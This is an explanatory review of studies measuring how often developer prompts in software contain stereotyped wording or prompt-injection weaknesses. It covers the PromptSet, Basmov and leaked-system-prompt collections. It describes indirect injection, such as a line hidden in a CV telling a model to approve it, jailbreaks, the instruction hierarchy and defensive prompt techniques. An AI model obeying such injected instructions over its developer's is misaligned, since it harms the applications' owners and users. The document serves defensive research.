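# How Common Biased Wording and Prompt-Injection Weaknesses Are in the Prompts Built into Software

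## Developer prompts, biased wording and prompt injection explained

A developer prompt is an instruction to a large language model (LLM) that a programmer writes in advance and stores in a piece of software. An LLM is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply; ChatGPT runs on one. Many ordinary programs now use an LLM for tasks such as summarising a document or answering a customer. These programs are called LLM-integrated applications. When the user types a question or clicks a button, the program sends the model the developer prompt together with whatever the user supplied. The user does not normally see the prompt.

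A developer prompt is mostly plain language, so it can have flaws that no compiler will catch. Its wording can contain a stereotype, which may then bias the answers every user of the program gets. Text that the program inserts into the prompt can also override the developer's instructions, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

### Where the prompt sits in a program

In *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair*, Rzig, Paul and colleagues (2025) looked for biased wording and prompt-injection weaknesses in open-source code, and they print a short function that shows the basic mechanism. The function takes a product description as its only input and joins it to a sentence the developer wrote, which sets up a conversation with an "AI Customer Segment Recommender" and asks for an insightful observation about the product. It then sends the combined text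 to an OpenAI model and passes the reply to the rest of the program. Whoever supplies the description controls only that part of the text, but the model receives a single string with nothing to mark where the developer's words end and the description begins.

The gap that the description fills is a placeholder, which Rzig and colleagues call a "prompt hole". Some programmers write it as a name in curly braces and others join the pieces of text with plus signs, with the same result. The value can come from the user's typing, a file, a database or a web search. Most developer prompts serve a single exchange with the model, and placeholders are usually the only way for a user to influence the prompt. In tools for trying out models, however, the user may write the whole prompt.

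A fuller example, also from Rzig and colleagues, is the "Pr. Vivian" prompt in blob42's *Instrukt*, an open-source terminal program that lets people ask questions about their own documents and code. The prompt tells the model that it is Pr. Vivian, that its style is conversational, and that it should get straight to the point. It also tells the model to answer from the "pieces of context" below, admit when it does not know, include snippets from the context, and stay in role throughout. A row of dashes and a single placeholder, {context}, follow these instructions.

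To fill that placeholder, the program first splits the files in a folder chosen by the user into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When the user asks a question, the program looks up passages that seem relevant, replaces {context} with them and sends the result to the model. The prompt has no placeholder for the question, which is presumably sent as a separate message. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it is common in commercial products too. For example, Perso AI requires customers to put a {context} placeholder in the prompt if they want answers based on their uploaded documents.

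Many developer prompts go to the model in a reserved slot before the conversation and are meant to govern everything after it. A prompt in that slot is called a system prompt, though the names of the slots vary. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI and "developer" messages come from the application's author. Here, as in most of the research literature, "system prompt" means the message written by the application's author.

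### Two kinds of social bias, and a different thing with a similar name

An explicitly biased prompt contains an assumption or stereotype about a group in its wording. For example, one prompt that Rzig and colleagues collected for summarizing a LinkedIn profile refers to "his career path", although the profile could belong to someone of any gender. A reader can spot the bias without running a model.

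A bias-prone prompt is neutrally worded but still tends to produce stereotyped answers. Rzig and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a friendly secretary named KC. The prompt doesn't mention gender, but a model that has learned to associate secretaries with women may assume KC is a woman. The same prompt could therefore be bias-prone with one model and harmless with another.

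Rzig and colleagues see a risk that the typically female name in Pr. Vivian may push the model towards stereotypically female answers. One would have to test how much a name matters when the model is answering questions about source code.

In software engineering, "bias" in prompts can also mean cognitive bias, of the kind psychologists find in human judgment. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) studies shifts in a model's decisions that come only from the wording of a request and not from the logic of the task. It distinguishes eight kinds of cue. For example, "go back to the first solution" is an anchoring cue because it ties the decision to a starting point. Ending a sentence with "right?" invites confirmation, calling an option "popular" appeals to the crowd, and "I read somewhere" relies on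 whatever example comes to mind. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) studies a narrower, numerical kind of anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it even when the number is irrelevant to the answer.

These cues can lead to a bad decision without stereotyping anyone, and Sovrano and colleagues explicitly exclude gender bias and related biases from their study. The cues are also harder to identify from the text alone, since a request to restore an earlier version is sometimes correct. A rate for one kind of bias therefore doesn't show how common the other is. The Vivian prompt contains no obvious cue for cognitive bias.

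### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection occurs when an application passes text to a model as data and the model follows it as an instruction, against the developer's intent. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He places the mistake in the application, where developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's reply as though a firm boundary had separated the two.

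Prompt injection is direct when it comes from the application's own user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who tries to get something other than translations out of a translation service. Injection is indirect when it arrives in outside content, such as a web page or a customer review, so the attacker doesn't need to use the application directly. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the user but plays no part in the attack.

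Both routes exist for Pr. Vivian, but the {context} placeholder is the more serious one. Someone who runs *Instrukt* on their own computer and pays for the model with their own OpenAI key gains very little by hijacking it. But if the indexed folder holds a document or code library written by a stranger, and the stranger included a sentence addressed to the model, the program may retrieve that passage and paste it directly beneath the developer's instructions.

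People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, but a jailbreak tries to get past the safety behaviour that the model's maker trained into it, for instance by tricking a chatbot into helping with a phishing email. It need not conflict with anything the application's developer wrote. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by the parties involved. Jailbreaking involves the model's provider and an untrusted user. Injection also involves the application's developer, and the untrusted party may be either the user or an outside source of data. An injected instruction can also look harmless. Asking a shop's customer-service bot to write some code breaks no provider's safety rule, but if the bot complies, the shop pays for work unrelated to its business.

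The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking isn't always clear. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. A rough distinction is enough for measuring developer prompts. An injection test checks whether the application still does the job its developer gave it, while a jailbreak test checks whether the model still follows its maker's rules.

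### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which parameterised queries have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a vulnerable program pastes them into a query that the database then runs. With a parameterised query, the program fixes the query's structure first and passes the user's input separately as a value, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

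A language model has no separate channel of that kind. It repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages are all part of that one sequence. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The row of dashes that marks the end of the instructions in the Vivian prompt is also made of tokens. It may help the model distinguish the instructions from the data, but it cannot enforce the separation.

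Model makers add markers around each message to record its role, such as system, user or tool (a tool is any program whose output the model reads, such as a web search). Ye and colleagues argue that these markers are weaker than they look, because models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which an attacker controls in injected text. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said in a June talk that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

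David C prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but he thinks a language model may always remain confusable, and that if so, it is sensible to limit what the model can do.

### What the instruction hierarchy adds

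The main attempt to fix this inside the model is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2024. It trains a model to give more authority to the system prompt than to the user, and more to the user than to web pages and other tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule formally. The levels run from $L_0$, the most privileged, to $L_{k-1}$, the least. For any two levels $L_i$ and $L_j$ with $i < j$, the model must follow $L_i$ if their instructions conflict, and both if they are compatible. With five levels (platform rules, developer's system prompt, per-user settings, user message, data and tool output), the rule covers ten pairs.

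The clause about compatible instructions makes the training difficult. A model that ignored every lower-level instruction would resist injection well but be nearly useless, since a car-sales bot ought to speak Spanish when a user asks it to. Wallace and colleagues therefore built two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. Narrow tasks such as summarising are simpler, because the model should not follow any instruction inside the text. If it is asked to list the verbs in a passage that contains a command, it should include the command's verbs in the list.

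OpenAI's *Model Spec* goes further than the formal rule for outside content. It gives tool output and quoted or untrusted text no authority by default, so a model should ignore even a harmless instruction in a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

The hierarchy works only if the application puts each text in the right message. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn about the common template that asks for a summary and then pastes the text in after a colon. They advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate user message. The Vivian prompt does what they warn against. If a program sends it as a system prompt with the passages already pasted in, a stranger's sentence in those passages gets the developer's authority,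 and even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly has a reason to obey it. Even when each text is in the right message, the model has only learned the hierarchy through training, which makes it less likely to obey injected text but doesn't rule it out. David C describes such methods as adding a distinction on top of a technology that does not have one.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

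Statements like "a tenth of prompts are vulnerable" and "a tenth of attacks succeed" sound alike and measure different things.

| Quantity | What is counted | Out of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | Prompts (or applications) with the weakness | All prompts (or applications) in the sample |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that give the attacker the intended result | All attempts |
| Exposure | Applications where text from untrusted people reaches the model | All applications in the sample |
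| Attacks seen | Injected texts that somebody has found in the wild | Often nothing; it is a bare count |

Suppose a tester tries 40 injections on each of 100 prompts, and exactly one succeeds against each prompt. If a single success is enough to call a prompt vulnerable, prevalence is 100%, but the attack success rate is 2.5%. A headline could correctly use either figure. Biased wording can likewise be measured by the share of prompts that are bias-prone or by how often any one of them draws a stereotyped answer.

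Exposure depends on how people use the program, so the prompt alone doesn't show it. The Vivian prompt may be weak and still face no attacker if the program indexes only the user's own notes. The same prompt is exposed if the index covers a folder of downloaded files, and *Instrukt*'s roadmap also lists loading web pages. A carefully worded prompt might hold up even when it takes in text from the whole internet.

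The number of attacks observed depends on how hard people have looked and on whether attackers have tried. An injected sentence can sit on a web page that no application ever reads, and a successful injection may leave no public trace.

Multiplying prevalence, exposure and success rate gives the chance that an application is successfully attacked only if the three are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers who expect attacks may write more careful prompts, and those who paste customer reviews into a system prompt may be careless in other ways too.

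## Where the samples of prompts come from

Estimates of how common these problems are depend on which prompts researchers sampled. Researchers have drawn mainly on public source code on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their projects, and on the system prompts of commercial products, which mostly become public through leaks. The prompts from these two sources differ greatly in who wrote them and how many people use them.

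### PromptSet and its fragments

Several studies of prompts in code start from a collection that Pister, Paul and colleagues released in February 2024 with their paper *PromptSet*. They searched GitHub for Python files that use any of four popular libraries for calling language models (openai, anthropic, cohere and langchain), skipping forks, which are copies of other people's projects. About 153,000 files matched, but GitHub limits downloads, so they retrieved 93,142 (roughly 61%). They last collected files on 10 January 2024.

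Their tool parses each file and extracts text from the places where a prompt is likely to be: the text that a program passes to a model, the "content" field of chat messages, and any variable whose name contains "prompt" or "template". The variable-name rule produced the most matches, and Pister and colleagues concede that it could be noisy. They extracted 118,862 prompts, 61,448 of them unique, from 20,598 repositories (a repository is one project's folder on GitHub).

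The tool also missed some prompts. It found none in 56,030 of the downloaded files, more than half. Pister and colleagues read 200 of those files and found prompts in 36. If that rate holds for the rest, about 10,000 files contain prompts that PromptSet lacks. PromptSet also has no prompts from closed-source software or from programs in JavaScript, which many developers use to build LLM applications. Its programs most often call gpt-3.5-turbo, davinci-003 and gpt-4, so the prompts come largely from ChatGPT's first year or so.

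A bigger problem for anyone auditing the prompts is that many are incomplete. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) read through PromptSet for *Prompting in the Wild*, their study of how developers change prompts over time, and found entries with no prompt at all and many with only a few words. This happens because developers often keep parts of a prompt, such as the task and the examples, in separate variables and join them only when the program calls the model. PromptSet then lists each part as a separate prompt.

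Fragments can distort a prevalence figure in either direction. If a developer's instructions are in one string and the placeholder is in another, the instructions look as though no outside text can reach them. Splitting also changes the denominator, because a biased prompt in three pieces may count as one biased prompt and two clean ones.

Researchers have cleaned PromptSet mainly by length. Tafreshipour and colleagues removed empty entries, prompts that were not in English or contained non-ASCII characters (ASCII is the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols), and prompts under 15 words, which left 32,819. Rzig and colleagues used a lower length cutoff. They dropped the quarter of the 61,448 prompts that had 31 characters or fewer, judging most of these to be garbled or trivial, which left 45,747. They then removed 5,174 more as non-English because they contained characters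 that were neither ASCII nor emoji, leaving 40,573. Because this rule checks only characters, it would remove an English prompt with a curly quotation mark and keep an Indonesian prompt written in unaccented letters.

A study's length cut-off affects which biased prompts it can find. The prompt about a friendly secretary named KC has 38 characters, so Rzig and colleagues kept it, but Tafreshipour and colleagues would have discarded it because it has only seven words. Very short personas like this one are often worthless fragments, but some are the whole system prompt.

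### A sample that favours prompts with many placeholders

Testing all 40,573 prompts would have cost too much, because each test needs several calls to a model. Rzig and colleagues therefore grouped the prompts by number of placeholders and drew a random sample from each group. Each sample was large enough to estimate a percentage for its group to within five points, with 95% confidence. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

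| Placeholders | Prompts after cleaning | Prompts in the sample | Share sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20,620 | 378 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 9,427 | 370 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6,154 | 362 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 2,204 | 328 | 14.9% |
| 4 | 1,503 | 282 | 18.8% |
| 5 | 464 | 211 | 45.5% |
| 6 or more | 651 | 242 | 37.2% |

The sample has 2,173 prompts. (The group sizes add up to 41,023, which is 450 more than the stated 40,573, but the gap is too small to matter here.) A large group needs only slightly more prompts than a small one for the same precision, so the sample has quite different proportions from the collection. The share of prompts without a placeholder falls from half of the collection to 17% of the sample, and the share with three or more rises from 12% to 49%.

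Rzig and colleagues call the sample representative. That is true within each group, but an overall rate needs weights. If $p_h$ is the rate of some fault in group $h$, and the group has $N_h$ of the $N$ prompts in the collection, the rate in the collection is

$$p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\, p_h .$$

Dividing the number of faulty prompts by 2,173 weights each group by its share of the sample rather than its share of the collection. If a fault affected 20% of prompts that have a placeholder and none of the others, this division would give about 16.5%, while the rate in the collection would be about 10%. The difference could be large for injection, which normally needs a placeholder. For biased wording, it depends on whether prompts with many placeholders are more or less biased than the rest.

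### A newer collection with whole prompts

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, confirmed that PromptSet contains many fragments and built a collection of similar size, putting more effort into reassembling the prompts. They searched GitHub for Python files that use either `chat.completions.create`, the standard call for sending a list of chat messages to a model, or `PromptTemplate`, a component of the LangChain library that stores a prompt with named placeholders.

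For each call, their program works backwards to find the prompt's text. If the prompt is in a variable, it looks up what the developer assigned to it. If the call is inside a function, it finds where other code uses the function, even in other files of the project, and fills in the values from there. In one app that writes tweets, the code sets the topic to "AI" and the mood to "funny", so the recovered prompt asks for a funny tweet about AI. The prompt also includes earlier tweets to imitate, but the app fetches these only when it runs, so that part remains a placeholder. The remaining placeholders are a better guide to exposure to prompt injection than all the placeholders in the original prompt, because the developer has already fixed the values of the others.

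This process produced 145,553 items. Basmov and colleagues removed exact repeats and items without meaningful text, which left 85,209, and then removed copies of the same prompt in different files. The final collection has 57,640 unique prompts, 36,916 from the chat interface and 20,724 from `PromptTemplate`. The most copied prompt, an instruction to answer a question from the context provided, appeared 580 times but counts once in the final collection. If it were vulnerable, hundreds of files would have the weakness, but a prevalence figure based on unique prompts would barely change.

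English accounts for about 85% of the text whose language could be identified, but the prompts cover 62 languages, and 4,721 prompts contain no English. Chinese, Korean, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese each account for more than 1%. Audits that keep only English prompts can't show whether stereotypes are more common in languages that mark gender in most sentences.

Basmov and colleagues identified a subject area for 57% of the prompts. Education is the most common, with 8.4% of the labels, followed by software development (7.8%), business and commerce (5.6%), healthcare (5.0%) and technology (5.0%). Human resources accounts for 3.2%, or 1,607 prompts, and biased wording could do more harm there than in a program that writes tweets.

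A language model assigned all of these labels. One expert checked its labels on 100 random prompts, half from each interface. Accuracy was 98.5% for prompting techniques, 93.0% for the language of the prompt, 90.6% for the subject area, 81.9% for the structure of the context, 69.4% for the extraction of the directions and 60.4% for the type of output. The figures on language and subject are therefore fairly reliable, but those on output type are weak. Most of the language errors occurred because the model labelled a bare placeholder as English.

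The collection also differs greatly from the cleaned PromptSet in how many prompts appear to receive text at run time. Basmov and colleagues found supporting context in 89% of prompts, and in 94% of those cases the program supplied it as input, which is about 84% of all prompts. In the cleaned PromptSet, only half of the prompts have a placeholder of any kind. The fragments probably explain much of this gap, since a loose piece of instruction has no placeholder even when the finished prompt does. The choice of interfaces may also explain part of it, because developers use `PromptTemplate` when they want placeholders.

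Basmov and colleagues acknowledge that they left out closed-source projects, other programming languages, and projects that wrap model calls in their own code. Their sample would also miss programs that call Google's library directly. They also left out prompts for agents, which are programs where a model uses tools to work through a task in repeated steps. This is a serious gap for a study of injection because agents can do more damage when someone hijacks them.

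### Which message the outside text goes in

In the Basmov collection, 64% of chat prompts have two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message, which is the separation the instruction hierarchy relies on. Another 27% have a single message, which is a user message in 70% of cases and a system message in 28%. So about 19% of all chat prompts put everything in a user message and about 8% put everything in a system message, and neither arrangement separates the developer's instructions from inserted text.

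Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, counted missing system messages in 692 open-source projects. A code smell is a pattern that tends to cause trouble later, though it isn't necessarily a bug. They took most of the projects from a GitHub search for recently updated repositories with at least three stars (user bookmarks) and added 100 from an earlier study. In 175 of the 692 projects (25%), at least one file called a chat model without a system message. They warn that omitting it can make a program more susceptible to prompt injection when the user's content is untrusted.

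In a hand-labelled sample, the detector found 16 of 17 missing system messages and raised no false alarms. But it reads one file at a time, and some projects add the system message in another file or through a framework, so some of the 175 may have one.

A program can have a system message and still mix instructions with data. Pister and colleagues print an example from their GitHub search, a file that extracts keywords from Korean text. The program pastes the text straight into the system message and has no user message. A check for missing system messages would pass this file, even though the file does what Wallace and colleagues advise developers to avoid.

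### System prompts from commercial products

For products like ChatGPT and Claude, researchers depend mostly on leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four collections that volunteers maintain on GitHub, gathering 407 system prompts from 62 vendors in June and July 2026, or 370 after allowing for near-duplicates. They include 155 prompts for chat assistants and 108 for coding agents. Just over half of the files come from OpenAI (113) and Anthropic (97), so the collection is less varied than the number of vendors suggests.

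Only 31 of the 407 are official, all from Anthropic's published release notes. The rest are extractions or reconstructions that nobody can fully verify, and 341 files have no near-duplicate in another collection for comparison. For five Claude models, however, Patsakis and colleagues found both an official and a leaked prompt. In four cases, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the official text's five-word sequences. For the fifth model, Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%.

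Those pairs also show why published prompts alone would be a poor sample. The official versions average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy takes up about a third of the official text and 9% of the leaked text. Most of the leaked text describes tools and how to use them. An audit of the official versions would miss most of the instructions for handling files, web pages and other outside content.

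Patsakis and colleagues split the prompts into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted each block by its keywords. Instructions about tools and protocols made up 58% of the classified words, safety policy 5.4%, and explicit language about injection boundaries 0.2%. At that rate, a chat prompt of average length (5,630 words) would have about 11 words on injection boundaries.

The 0.2% is a rough figure. The classifier puts each block in one category, so a sentence about untrusted web pages in a long paragraph about browsing counts as tool instructions. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and the classifier was right on 35, or 73%. For injection boundaries it was right on five of six. This check measures how many blocks in a category belong there, not how many injection warnings ended up in other categories. The scoring was also done by an automated keyword procedure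 rather than independent human coders. The true share could be several times higher and still be small. But a short instruction can matter a great deal, so word count is a poor measure of how well a prompt resists attack.

Patsakis and colleagues' count of defensive techniques is more useful. They searched 95 prompts, covering all 62 vendors, for five techniques: telling the model not to reveal its prompt, stating whose instructions take precedence, marking outside text as data only, telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in that text, and explicitly refusing jailbreaks. They found at least one technique at 35 vendors (56%), most of which used only the instruction not to reveal the prompt. Seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more.

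Telling a model to keep its prompt secret does not separate instructions from data, and Patsakis and colleagues note that the leaks are a reason to doubt that it even keeps the prompt secret. The seven vendors above use three or more techniques, six others use exactly two, and Notion and Vercel each use one technique other than secrecy. In total, 15 of 62 vendors (24%) have wording that goes beyond non-disclosure. The other 47 may still have defences that a search of the prompt would not find, such as a model trained on the instruction hierarchy or a filter that checks the text first.

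Two other collections contain similar kinds of prompts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined system prompts from 88 commercial products and classified 3,249 instructions as protecting users or working against them. One of their eight dimensions is fairness, so their audit is more relevant to biased wording than to injection. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) is based on 1,309 system prompts from nine sources. This collection is larger because it includes prompts that people wrote for their own chatbots on platforms such as CustomGPT, as well as official releases and prompts from closed products.

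### Hobby code, production code and flagship products

Anyone can put code on GitHub, and most projects there have few users. Tafreshipour and colleagues narrowed PromptSet to popular, maintained software by requiring at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of active development. Of the 18,692 repositories left after cleaning, 1,568, or about 8%, met all three requirements.

Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, used a looser filter, requiring only five stars and an update within the past year, and kept 1,525 repositories after their own cleaning. These include a code-refactoring tool from Uber that more than 200 developers had adopted, and TaskWeaver, a data-analysis agent from Microsoft. PromptSet therefore contains production software, but a random sample will contain little of it. Rzig and colleagues applied no popularity filter, and they noticed "toy prompts"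 in the collection that they considered unlike production code.

Sampling popular projects could bias the results in either direction. More people have read these projects' prompts, so someone may have fixed the worst wording. But the prompts may also be longer and take in more outside text, which would give attackers more places to inject instructions.

| Collection | What it can stand for | What it leaves out |
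| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptSet, including the sample by Rzig and colleagues | Mostly hobby projects and demos in Python, up to January 2024 | Many whole prompts; closed-source code |
| Subsets filtered by Mao and colleagues and by Tafreshipour and colleagues | Open-source software that people maintain and use | Small projects; closed-source code |
| Basmov and colleagues | Mostly whole prompts from open-source Python projects of any size | Agents; other interfaces; closed-source code |
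| Chenail-Larcher and colleagues | Recently updated open-source projects, many of them small | Settings outside the file that makes the call |
| Patsakis and colleagues | Flagship chatbots and coding agents | Ordinary business software; verified texts for most vendors |

GitHub also has repositories that store only prompts. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) covers 24,800 prompts from 92 of them. These prompts show what people write and share, but without the surrounding code, researchers can't tell whether an application uses a prompt or where its inputs come from.

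The largest gap is closed-source business software, such as a bank's customer-service bot or the CV-scoring system in David C's example. These programs can handle text from strangers and make decisions about real people, but their prompts rarely appear on GitHub, and few of their makers are well known enough to attract leaks. Open-source code contains prompts for the same jobs, including the 1,607 that Basmov and colleagues labelled as human resources, but the code alone doesn't show whether any of those programs has scored a real applicant.

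## Audits of prompt text for biased wording

Rzig and colleagues used a language model to classify their sampled prompts and found that 3.46% were explicitly biased or bias-prone. The model did well on a test for gender bias but badly on tests for racial and sexuality bias. No other audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often developers embed stereotyped wording in their software.

### Filling the gaps and asking a judge

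A prompt with empty placeholders is hard to assess because much of its meaning may come from values supplied only at run time. Rzig and colleagues therefore had a language model invent a plausible value for each placeholder, given the prompt's text and the variable's name but none of the surrounding code. For an assistant that handles user requests, the model filled in "today" for the date, "3:00 PM" for the time and a question about upcoming meetings for the request. It filled the placeholders from left to right so that each value could fit the earlier ones, which gave more consistent results than inventing them independently.

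Rzig and colleagues generally used one value per placeholder, since trying several would have multiplied the number of combinations. But a single value can hide biased wording. The LinkedIn prompt asks for a summary of "his career path", which looks correct if the invented profile belongs to someone called John. They added safeguards against the opposite error, where an invented value introduces a bias that the developer didn't write.

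They then gave the completed prompt to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, with instructions to look for one kind of bias (gender, race or sexuality). The instructions included an explicitly biased prompt, a bias-prone prompt and an unbiased prompt as examples, each with the expected answer. GPT-4o returned separate verdicts on whether the prompt was explicitly biased and whether it was bias-prone, along with an explanation.

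Explicit bias and bias-proneness call for different evidence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, distinguish checks that examine a prompt's text from checks that run the prompt on a model and count the failures. Bias-proneness is about what a model will do, but Rzig and colleagues had GPT-4o judge both it and explicit bias from the text alone. In their figures, "bias-prone" means that GPT-4o predicted stereotyped answers, and they did not run all the prompts to check these predictions.

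### What GPT-4o flagged

| Kind of bias | Explicitly biased | Bias-prone only | Total | Flagged cases (inferred) | F1 score on a benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2.46% | 0.57% | 3.03% | 64 | 0.93 |
| Race | 0.09% | 0.66% | 0.75% | 16 | 0.46 |
| Sexuality | 0.09% | none reported | 0.09% | 2 | 0.13 |

The three totals add up to 3.87%, more than the overall 3.46%, presumably because GPT-4o flagged some prompts for more than one kind of bias.

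Rzig and colleagues published percentages without counts, so the counts in the table are inferred from their later attempt to repair the flagged prompts. They report success in 82.81% of gender cases, 12.5% of race cases, 50% of sexuality cases and 68.29% of all cases. Repairing 53 of 64, 2 of 16 and 1 of 2 would give those rates, and together they make 56 of 82, which is 68.29%. The same counts also reproduce the prevalence figures if the total was about 2,110 prompts, slightly fewer than the stated 2,173. *Developer Prompts in Practice*, a conference version of the study, gives the same percentages for a sample of 2,320. These differences are too small to change the overall findings, but they mean that the second decimal place of the prevalence figures is not meaningful.

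By this count, about 52 of the 82 cases are explicit gender bias. One is the LinkedIn prompt, which has four placeholders, for the person's name, headline, description and work experience, and ends by asking for "notable and unusual recent facts about him". Earlier it says "this person's career path", so the developer probably didn't notice the inconsistency. The model may therefore misgender a woman, although it could infer the right pronoun from her name.

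The prompt about KC, the friendly secretary, comes from the same project. When Rzig and colleagues asked the model for KC's hobbies in one sentence, the answer included mystery novels and new recipes. When they changed the name to Jack, the answer included painting landscapes and playing the guitar. They considered the first answer typically female and the second more typically male. But they show only one answer for each name, and landscape painting is hardly a male stereotype, so the pair illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

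There is better evidence that models attach a gender to a job. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million fictional workers that four models had generated for 41 US occupations, and found that the models mostly gave each occupation a single dominant gender. The 0.57% therefore looks low, because any prompt that gives the model a job title could count as bias-prone, including one that begins "You are an experienced programmer". It would also be reasonable to leave those prompts out, since most such programs never ask the model about its hobbies and the assumed gender may never show in the output. The rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as bias-prone, and three worked examples are not enough to define that.

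### How much weight the rates can bear

To check GPT-4o's verdicts, Rzig and colleagues ran it on benchmarks of texts that other researchers had labelled, none of which consists of developer prompts. On the gender bias benchmark, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.93, against 0.81 for BERT, an older and much smaller language model trained on parts of that benchmark. The worked examples helped only a little, since GPT-4o scored 0.90 with none and 0.92 with one.

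For race and sexuality they found no dedicated benchmark and used a broader one that includes both among other kinds of bias. GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.13, while a small model trained for the task had scored 0.59. Rzig and colleagues write that these results lend credence to the detector's accuracy, which is hard to accept. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of faults that the detector finds:

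$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is never lower than the smaller of the two, so a score of 0.13 means that GPT-4o missed at least 87% of the cases, or that at least 87% of its alarms were wrong, or both.

GPT-4o may have scored badly because the benchmark's labels combine many kinds of bias. A detector that looks for only one kind would score badly against such labels even if it detected that kind well. The rates for race and sexuality would still be unvalidated, however. The counts are also very small. Even if a perfect detector had found two cases in 2,110 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.01% to 0.34%. The sexuality figure provides almost no information, and the race figure provides little more.

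The gender rate is more reliable, but an F1 of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of the flagged prompts are biased. When a fault is rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are biased, and that a detector flags 93% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 28 biased prompts and about 10 clean ones. About a quarter of its flags would be false, and counting flags would give a rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 3%. If it flagged 3% of the clean prompts, slightly more than half of its flags would be false.

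These numbers are only an illustration, because Rzig and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for developer prompts. Readers can't work out that rate from a benchmark score, because the score also depends on how many of the benchmark's texts are biased. The example detector, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would score 0.96 on a benchmark where half the texts are biased and about 0.83 on the 1,000 prompts. Rzig and colleagues mention human validation in general terms but don't report how many of the flagged prompts a person confirmed, although about 82 prompts would be few enough to check by hand.

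Simpler tools also raise false alarms. Patsakis and colleagues ran PromptLint, a checker that works from fixed rules, on their 407 system prompts. Its rule for passwords and other secrets left in a prompt flagged four files, all of them wrongly, because the prompts only contained instructions for handling such secrets.

A newer model might judge better than GPT-4o. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, 2026) compared models' verdicts with human labels and found that Google's Gemini reached 84.0% precision and 95.7% recall. The best open-source model, qwen3-coder, reached 68.64% and 80.22%. But the test used AI-generated code and built on an existing collection of biased examples. Precision would be lower in a population where only a few items in a hundred are biased.

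The published rate is also uncertain because Rzig and colleagues oversampled prompts with many placeholders and don't mention weighting the results to correct for it. Based on their group sizes, each sampled prompt without a placeholder, like KC's, represents about 55 in the cleaned collection, while each one with four, like the LinkedIn prompt, represents about five. They don't say how the biased prompts were spread across the groups. The rate in the collection would be almost 10% if none of the biased prompts had a placeholder, and about 0.4% if all of them had five. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate could easily be half or double the published one.

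### A check on prompts that developers typed into ChatGPT

Sovrano and colleagues had a person read every flagged prompt, but they were looking for cues to cognitive bias, not stereotypes. They used DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT containing 35,784 prompts.

The researchers first trained a small classifier on pairs of software dilemmas that differ only in whether the text contains a biasing cue. It flagged 9,620 of the DevGPT prompts. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then kept the 5,269 that were about coding and picked out 239 of those that seemed to contain an explicit cue. One of the researchers read all 239 and confirmed 97.

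Even after three rounds of automatic screening, 59% of the final alarms were false. Most of the errors came from words that have an ordinary technical meaning. For instance, "use this code" can look like an anchor when it is just an instruction. Manual review lowered the estimated share of coding prompts with a cue from 4.5% to 1.84%.

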